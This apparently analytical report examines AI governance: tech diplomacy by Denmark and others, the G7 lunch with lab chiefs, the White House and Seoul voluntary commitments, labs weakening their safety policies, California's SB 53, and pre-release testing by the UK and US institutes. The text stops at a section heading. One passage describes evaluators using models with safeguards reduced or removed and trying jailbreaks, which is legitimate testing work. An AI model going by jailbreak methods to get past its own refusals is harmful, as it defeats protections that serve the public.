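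Klynge's successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, writes in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Updating diplomacy* that the office also regularly contributes to national technology policy and has made other ministries more aware of the security side of technology. The office's strategy for 2021 to 2023 came with 21 published performance indicators.

Much of the work is ordinary diplomacy with other states. Denmark and Australia lead a network of cyber and technology ambassadors. *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that more than 30 countries attend a yearly retreat and that a democracy initiative has over 200 partners. Ittelson and Rauchbauer add that Denmark and its allies raised the effects of new technology on human rights at the UN Human Rights Council, and that the Danish office helped the UN's human rights staff open talks with Bay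 Area companies. These are real diplomatic achievements, but the number of partners isn't evidence that any company behaves differently.

### What other countries chose

By 2023, European governments had 43 technology outposts in the Bay Area and Asia-Pacific governments had 14. Poorer countries had very few. The table lists some of the forms that Ittelson and Rauchbauer describe.

| Country | Form | Main work |
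|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Local office under a global tech ambassador | Talks with companies, human rights, security |
| France | Global digital ambassador with a team of 30, plus a science office in the consulate | Digital policy abroad, promotion of French science |
| Switzerland | Consul general who is also tech ambassador, plus the Swissnex science network | Talks on digital rules, academic exchange |
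| Austria | Consulate run jointly with two business bodies | Dialogue with companies, human rights, investment |
| United Kingdom | Consul general who is also tech envoy | AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and other priority fields |
| Japan | Consulate, plus trade and industry agencies | Start-ups, innovation, business links |
| Ireland | Consulate shared by several government bodies | Attracting companies to Ireland |

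Swissnex has six offices around the world. It relies on public-private partnerships, and its staff focus on education, research and innovation. An office like this can learn a lot about new technology without asking a company to change anything.

Most of these governments want investment from the companies as well as good behaviour, and in Ireland's case investment is the main goal. A diplomat who must seek both has a reason to be lenient with a company that might open an office in their country. Some companies, in turn, told Ittelson and Rauchbauer that they saw governments mainly as customers and were reluctant to discuss wider policy.

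Companies also complained that they couldn't tell whom to contact in a government, and that some local envoys had little say in their own capitals. They praised Denmark for having a single, recognisable point of contact. The diplomats also had trouble finding the right person at a company, because companies reorganised without notice. They sometimes had to ask the US government or their own embassies in Washington for help.

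The European Union also has an office in San Francisco, in a corner of the Irish consulate. Unlike Denmark's diplomats, its staff represent a body that writes binding rules for technology companies. They told the USC Center on Public Diplomacy visitor that they spent their time travelling to Sacramento to talk to state legislators working on similar laws, instead of driving to company headquarters. They evidently considered this a better use of their time than meeting executives.

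### Did the companies want diplomatic relations?

A Danish Institute for International Studies policy brief from early in the post's second phase, *Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, concludes that companies did not want to engage in diplomatic relations and that poor access to their leaders hurt Danish ambitions. It calls the early goals far too broad and advises Denmark to stop trying to change companies' conduct through conversations with their executives. It recommends working through the EU and the UN instead, and funding research and investigative journalism on the harm that technology does to disadvantaged groups, which negotiators could use when drawing up rules.

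Meldgaard's account of the same years is more positive. She writes that access to headquarters makes a difference, especially when a government has a specific problem that a large company can help with. She found that an envoy has to offer something of value, that companies were interested in governments' concerns, and that companies differed from one another as much as countries do.

Meldgaard concedes that reaching the right level of a company takes time and effort, the same difficulty DIIS describes, but the two accounts disagree about whether the effort paid off. Neither names a product or policy that a company changed because Denmark asked, and such an example would do the most to settle the disagreement. Meldgaard was also assessing her own office, while DIIS was arguing for a different priority, inequality.

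Access seems to have improved. The companies' praise for the Danish model in 2023 would be odd if they were still refusing to talk, though Ittelson and Rauchbauer prepared their study in partnership with Swissnex, which has an interest in the success of such work. The Danish diplomats in Palo Alto dated the change to Mark Zuckerberg's first appearance before the US Congress in 2018, after which it became clear that the industry's reputation could suffer. If they are right, pressure from the United States made the companies more willing to talk to Denmark.

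### The first ambassador joins Microsoft

In 2020 Klynge left the foreign service to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe, an example of the revolving door between government and industry. Microsoft was a natural destination because it has its own digital diplomacy department, and diplomats outside the Bay Area mentioned it to Ittelson and Rauchbauer more often than any other company that practises diplomacy.

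Klynge's move to Microsoft is not evidence that he favoured the company while in office. He could not waive fines or grant licences, so he had less to offer a future employer than a regulator would. But an envoy's main assets are contacts and an understanding of how governments think, and an envoy keeps both after leaving the post. Microsoft gained someone who knew from experience how a European government prepares for a meeting with a technology company. A waiting period before such a job would reduce the problem but would make the post less attractive to good candidates.

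### Closer to Brussels

The ministry later moved the ambassador's base to Copenhagen and left a team in California. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark Seeks to Strengthen European Tech Diplomacy and Global Engagement* gives several reasons, including the war in Europe, growing rivalry over technology, and the need to work with other EU members in Brussels. Meldgaard added that relations with the American companies were mature enough for the California team to handle day to day. The move can also be read as bringing the ambassador closer to the people who make the rules.

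The office's aims changed along with its location. In its 2021 strategy, Denmark asked large companies to meet their social responsibilities, uphold democracy and protect Danes' security. Meldgaard told Euronews in 2024 that the next strategy would focus on making Europe a "tech superpower" able to compete with American and Chinese companies. The ministry still lists transparency, human rights and democratic control of technology among its goals. DIIS had warned against mixing political pressure with commercial promotion. A country that wants to build rivals to the American companies may find it harder to present itself to them as a neutral partner.

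### What an envoy without regulatory power can get

Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the Diplo Foundation, told Euronews that Denmark cannot negotiate AI rules with technology companies because that is the EU's responsibility. He named cybersecurity as an exception, where member states can make their own laws. DIIS doubts that this exception helps much, because it considers cyber regulation beyond Denmark's practical influence even where Denmark has a strong interest in it.

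Denmark has a vote on European rules, which companies care about. Suppose a proposed rule would cost a company $100 million a year, and Denmark's support raises its chance of passing by two percentage points. Winning Denmark over is worth at most $2 million a year to the company. For that amount, the company would meet the ambassador and perhaps do a small favour, but it would not redesign a profitable product.

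An envoy can learn early what companies are building, secure a contact to call in an emergency, and keep the government at home better informed. An envoy can also find out which other governments share a concern and organise them. This work is inexpensive, and a ministry that understands a technology before it has to vote on it will probably vote more sensibly.

An envoy can't verify what a company's executives say, punish a broken promise, or compel the company to hand over documents. If talks between Denmark and a company fail, the company carries on as before. A government can improve its position by offering something the company wants, as Britain does when it signs memorandums with labs and tests their models. Meldgaard likewise advises bringing something to the table.

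### The Christchurch Call

In March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary promises to remove terrorist and violent extremist material from the internet. Governments and companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, signed the same text. The companies had stronger reasons to sign than they had ever had to cooperate with Denmark's ambassador, because the public was horrified and Australia had just passed a law that threatened platforms with fines of up to a tenth of their turnover.

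The Christchurch attack was broadcast live for 17 minutes. When a gunman streamed a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the video service Twitch cut the stream within two minutes of the first shots. Twitch's owner, Amazon, had signed the Christchurch Call. Copies still drew millions of views on other sites. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the Call and how much from new laws and the companies' fear of another scandal. But the promise was specific enough that outsiders could check part of it by timing how long a stream stayed up.

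### Lab chiefs at the G7 table

On 17 June 2026 the G7 leaders held a working lunch with the heads of AI companies at Evian in France. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of President Trump, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat next to Macron, the host. Axios' *New global order* (2026) describes the executives as "treated like heads of nation-states". Altman had one-to-one meetings with many of the leaders. Several executives posed with Macron in front of a French flag, in the chair where a visiting president or prime minister would normally sit.

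Kirton (2026) writes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that only one earlier G7 summit had included a formal session with business leaders, a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. The G7 Research Group notes that Macron had invited Altman personally. Meta and Salesforce also sent senior executives. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, lists smaller labs from the other member countries, including Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, takes the view that the guest list reflected a wish not to depend on the United States.

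That wish had become urgent because, days earlier, the Trump administration had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had shut them off for everyone. Governments at Evian mostly asked the labs for reliable access, and Altman repeatedly heard that countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, said at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might give other countries or their companies a way around the American restrictions.

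The labs could not promise this access because the US government had just shown that it could take it away, so the most important negotiation was between governments. Altman acknowledged this limit when he told the leaders that OpenAI was an American company and would follow American law.

Anthropic's Amodei and Google DeepMind's Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI's Altman wanted an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that such standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models (Axios, 2026, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*).

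The labs were proposing the design of their own oversight at a lunch closed to the press. Altman warned the leaders against this, telling them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." A standards body that labs ask for need not be weak. Kirton points out that a common approach would spare companies from meeting eight different sets of rules, which gives them a legitimate commercial reason to want it. But the governments could have judged the idea better if they had brought a draft of their own.

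The immediate results were limited. In the G7 Information Centre's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), Macron listed nine unanimous statements, including one on children's safety online but none on AI as a whole. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) included a paragraph on frontier models. It asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks with technology companies and others, and asked cyber experts to share information, but it placed no duties on labs.

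Macron also said that the democracies had agreed to build a platform for common standards, which ministers would finalise in September. On 22 September G7 ministers discussed a council that would assess models before release, but nobody had yet set one up, according to La Presse Canadienne's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026). The ministers met again on 20 October. The chair's statement mentioned a high-level coordinating group only as an option and favoured using existing bodies with the voluntary cooperation of developers, according to Akinai's Japanese article *G7 Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2026).

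The labs made more definite promises in November, at a meeting Macron held in Paris and online with about 50 participants (Open Magazine, *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*). The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It lists the Evian meeting among the work it builds on. The Dutch government published the text as a "diplomatic statement" (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

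*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks a means of enforcement. An outside engineer could at least test a shutdown mechanism, if the lab allowed access.

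## The White House pledges of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

The Paris Call belongs to a line of public pledges that began in Washington in 2023. President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that those four companies, Amazon, Meta and Inflection made on 21 July. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, made the same promises in September, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had too.

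### What the companies promised

The White House signatories promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They pledged to protect their unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and to help outsiders find and report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, study social risks such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

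In July 2023 these promises covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that trailed the leaders could therefore release new models for a while before the promises applied to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further than the White House pledges. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, including xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it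 could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The Seoul text also gives the companies a good deal of freedom. Many duties apply only "as appropriate", and a company may withhold sensitive commercial information if publishing it would do more harm than good. Companies may also change their approach to any of the commitments if they explain the change publicly.

| Promise | Where made | Can an outsider check it? |
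|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, partly with outside experts | Both | Only if the company names the testers and dates |
| Share information about risks with governments | Both | No, only the recipients know |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Both | No, unless a theft becomes public |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Both | Yes, reward schemes are public |
| Mark AI-generated content | Both | Yes, by examining the output |
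| Report capabilities and limitations | Both | Yes, though not whether the report is complete |
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Seoul | Yes |
| Stop if risks stay above the thresholds | Seoul | Rarely, since outsiders seldom see unreleased models |
| Explain what part governments play in assessing risks | Seoul | Yes |

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own publications showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the question described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the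 remaining disagreements, which often arose because the commitments were vague.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. No other company scored above the average of 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six highest scores went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, but this is nearly the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. The companies with the most powerful models have larger safety teams and publish more research, which probably explains their scores better than their signing dates do.

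The promise to protect model weights had the lowest average score. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and the highest score was two thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with those scores. A zero doesn't prove that a company's security is poor, since the company may have withheld details of its defences that would help thieves.

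Companies have less excuse for averaging 34% on helping outsiders report flaws, because a reward scheme for finding flaws works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, and no company got the one for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. Half of them made no image or audio models and got most of their points for having nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other promise. Many of these companies already followed an industry standard for labelling images.

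The study measures disclosure, but with one exception the companies had never promised to disclose how they were keeping their pledges. It also can't show whether the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, for example, but a company selling a product would do that anyway. Some points were easy to get. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hides child exploitation from detection. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report after six months on what they have done about each promise and whether they would have done it without the pledge.

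### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework is easier to judge because it had a deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to keep every part of it. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025, by which time 20 had signed the Seoul commitments. Six of the original 16 signatories were not among the 12: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Signatories had promised to stop developing a model whose risks they could not control, but METR found no conditions for halting development in the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

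*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 12 companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On 65 weighted criteria, Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. That is a harsh standard for a young industry, and the scores measure the companies' written policies, not their conduct. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the technology's novelty cannot fully explain the low scores. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

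The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses conduct as well as documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, where an A is worth 4.

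These grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises. DeepSeek never signed either set of commitments, and the reviewers also considered matters that neither set mentions, such as military work. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates on AI risk. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly for others to adapt. The index is still useful evidence that, sixteen months after the Seoul deadline, neither Mistral nor Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published a full safety framework.

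### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and said that it beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a lab describes how it built and tested a model. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a dated account of what followed. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, so it was not a neutral observer, but most of its timeline is based on Google's own documents and on press reports.

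| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google lets anyone use the model free of charge, labels it "experimental" and publishes no safety report |
| 3 April | A Google manager says there is no model card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | Google doesn't answer a journalist who asks whether government bodies tested the model |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card, which does not mention outside testers |
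| 28 April | Google adds a mention of outside testers but does not name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | British parliamentarians publish an open letter |

On 9 April, Fortune (2025) asked whether American or British government evaluators had received the model. Google had promised at Seoul to explain what part governments played in assessing its models.

PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Sixty parliamentarians had signed the letter when the press reported it, and it now has 63 signatures, including those of peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government agencies and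 other outsiders that test each model, with dates.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply. A spokesperson said that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The reply answered one of Fortune's questions almost five months late but did not give the dates of the tests. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March.

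Google has a fair defence on the timing of its report. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before deployment but set no date for publishing the results, and Google said it had tested the model internally before release. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because a model that anyone can use poses the same risks to the public whatever the company calls it.

The strongest charge is that Google did not disclose the role of governments. It had promised to explain how they were involved, "if at all", so it could have kept its word by saying that no government had tested the model before release. Google would not say even that when Fortune asked.

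Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, because the Seoul text provides for no judge or penalty. Other companies used similar arguments about definitions. Nolan reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". A company that defines "frontier" or "deployed" for itself can decide when its promises apply.

### How labs rewrote their own policies

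In 2025 and 2026, several labs changed their promises. In its February 2025 policy, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some circumstances. Stelling and colleagues found that in the August version, xAI had dropped the commitment to outside testing and said only that it "may" notify law enforcement.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its policy. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". One danger threshold had been a doubling of the speed of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. It is now a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which nobody can measure without choosing a baseline. The new version also allows the company to justify a release by comparing its risks with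 those of competitors' models. But the Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending the policy, in the same revision, to manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company.

In early 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally. By that summer, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did.

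A serious argument for such conditions is that if a careful lab stops while its rivals continue, the dangerous capability arrives anyway, and the rivals gain influence over how people use it. But standards based on competitors can slip without anyone breaking a rule. If each new model may be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market, ten releases at that limit raise the permitted risk by 63%.

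Under the Seoul text, companies could make these changes without anyone's consent, as long as they published their reasons. Anthropic explained its changes at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the xAI and Google DeepMind changes, which suggests that those two companies did not meet even this condition. The researchers add that a company might weaken a public document while keeping or improving its internal practice, but outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened.

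Some people inside a company could object to changes in its policy. Anthropic's board had to approve such changes and consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Neither represents a government, and in 2026 neither stopped Anthropic from removing the pause.

### The chemical industry's pledge

The chemical industry had tried a pledge of this kind. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes for safety and pollution. In its early years the programme had no compulsory outside inspection and no real penalty for members that fell short.

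Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested its effects in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox weighted these emissions by toxicity, adjusted for each factory's size and line of business, and compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Membership did not speed up improvement, and members may have improved more slowly. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme.

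King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because firms can benefit from the group's reputation without doing the work. The association later required outside certification.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, whereas journalists and researchers closely watch a handful of AI labs. But the chemical studies were possible only because a law had forced every factory to publish comparable figures. Nobody can yet run the same test on the AI pledges, because labs publish no equivalent measure of harm and few frontier developers did not sign.

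### When the promises became law in California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, made part of the Seoul commitments compulsory. Its strictest rules apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the wording quoted by METR. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

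When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, the law requires it to publish a report on its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Had this rule applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a report on 25 March 2025. Google might have argued that an experimental release was not a deployment, since the law exempts sharing a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but a court could then have decided whether that was right.

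The fines are small, at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category. If a product earns $500 million a year, delaying it by a month costs about $42 million. A lab that gained a month by breaking the law could pay the fine many times over, although a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force it to hand over internal documents.

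SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A prosecutor could act against a lab that broke a promise to notify the police, but not against one that had written only that it "may" notify them. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth".

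In February 2026, in an early accusation under the law, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI said that it had complied, and the dispute was about how to read the framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, so a watchdog that disagrees with a company has to persuade that office to act.

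### Did the pledges lead to law?

In September 2023 the Biden administration called the pledges "an important bridge to government action", and the companies said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The main advantage was speed. The White House secured the first signatures less than three months after its meeting with the four chief executives. Pledges also let governments see which practices work before making them compulsory.

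The voluntary commitments have not led to a lasting federal law. Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and his successor revoked it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the White House turned to voluntary commitments again with its Accord on Super Intelligence.

Britain was less explicit about what would come next. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

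The case that voluntary pledges helped lead to law is stronger in California and the EU. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, sixteen companies committed to them at Seoul in May 2024, and sixteen months later Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires them. The EU's code of practice also asks companies for such frameworks. Lawmakers might have acted without the pledges, but they would have had to devise their own format, and companies could more easily have called the requirement impractical.

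The pledges may also have slowed legislation by making it seem less urgent, though there is no good way to measure this. The model of background threats predicts that companies will promise less when a law becomes less likely. Labs did weaken their promises after January 2025, when federal regulation became less likely. But California and the EU were adding requirements in the same period and competition between labs was growing, so the timing fits more than one explanation.

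Laws that build on pledges can also have the same gaps. SB 53 requires a large lab to publish its danger thresholds and its plans for reducing risk, but not to stop work on a model that crosses those thresholds. A lab can remove its own promise to pause and still comply with that part of the law if it explains the change within 30 days.

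## The British and American institutes that test models by consent

The White House pledges and the Seoul commitments both called for outside experts to test labs' models. Some of the most important outside testers work for two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They test whether a model can, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. Neither body can order a lab to hand over a model, so they can test it before release only if the lab agrees.

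### How an institute gets a model

The institute and the lab usually sign a general agreement first, since a lab days from a launch has no time to negotiate one. When a new model is nearly ready, the lab gives the institute's testers an account they can use to send requests to the model, which normally stays on the lab's computers.

Chatbots refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks the ordinary version for help with a nerve agent may learn more about its refusals than about the model's capabilities. Labs can solve this by supplying a version that refuses less. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, labs frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Testers also attack the finished safeguards, looking for a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets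 past the refusals.

The institutes have to fit all this between the end of training and the launch, a period that the lab controls. An American executive order of June 2026 provides for government access for up to 30 days, but developers may decline.

The lab normally gets the results first so it can fix the problems the testers found, and it decides whether to launch the model. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through a task force of government specialists called TRAINS.

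The institutes' right to publish results is the least settled part of these arrangements. NIST's announcement of CAISI's latest agreements doesn't mention one. The June 2026 order makes early access subject to nondisclosure requirements, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out. Google DeepMind's plans with AISI include joint reports, according to IT Pro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*, but these also need the company's agreement.

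### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Several leading labs agreed there that governments should test their models. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had still not let the institute test a model before release.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on crime and national security rather than questions such as bias. IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* describes the renaming and a deal to use Anthropic's models in public services as parts of the same plan.

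The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own. It describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers can change its name, budget or purpose without a new law. AISI had more than 100 technical staff by the end of 2025. The government promised it £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

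In November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced another £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It does not give AISI's share. It puts the previous Spending Review's contribution at £200 million, which is less than the sum reported for AISI alone, so the two figures must count different things.

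*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls AISI highly effective. It credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with bringing technical talent into government for less than the private sector pays. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of these bodies, along with independent evaluators, use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. They can use it whether or not a lab cooperates with AISI, so AISI would keep this influence even if it lost access to labs' models.

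### What the British memoranda promise

Britain signed memorandums of understanding with three labs in 2025. None is legally binding, but they show what each side wanted from the other.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) begins with how Anthropic's tools could improve the way people find government services online. Testing comes two paragraphs later, in a statement that the parties "will continue their research collaboration" through AISI to understand what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. Nothing in the memorandum obliges Anthropic to provide a model. The final section covers possible work on science, the supply chain for advanced AI, support for start-ups, and Anthropic's data on how people use its models.

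DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) puts economic growth first. One section covers the use of OpenAI's models in government and business, including in justice, defence and education. The next covers infrastructure, possibly in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. The last section covers security. OpenAI and the government will work together to understand and reduce risks, and this work "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information with AISI.

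Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) mentions access to models. It promises AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", after sections on a possible "Gemini for Government" service and on scientific research. It doesn't define "priority", so a lab could keep this promise by giving AISI a model on the day it launches.

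| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
| First area of cooperation | Online public services | Use in government and business | Public services |
| Work with AISI | Continued joint research | Joint work on risks, possibly more information sharing | Priority access, joint research, information exchange |
| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
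| Right to publish findings | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

The commercial parts of these relationships moved ahead. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers. According to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, officials were already using an OpenAI model to sort public responses to consultations. In its press release announcing the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT (2025) also celebrated more than £24 billion of private investment in British technology that November, under a wider deal with the United States.

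Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* raises the suspicion that a government that depends on a company's tools will be more inclined to favour it in policy. There is no public sign that AISI has softened a result for this reason. But a minister who had to back AISI in a dispute with Anthropic would also have to consider the website Anthropic was helping to run.

The Google DeepMind memorandum addresses conflicts of interest in only one direction. It provides that taking part will neither help nor harm the company's bids for government contracts, but it contains no assurance that a contract won't affect how the government treats the company's safety tests.

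OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in resources for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The laboratory may do valuable work that the state couldn't otherwise afford. But if it ever has to judge its donors' models, its findings will need strong protection from the donors' influence.

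### The White House interrupts

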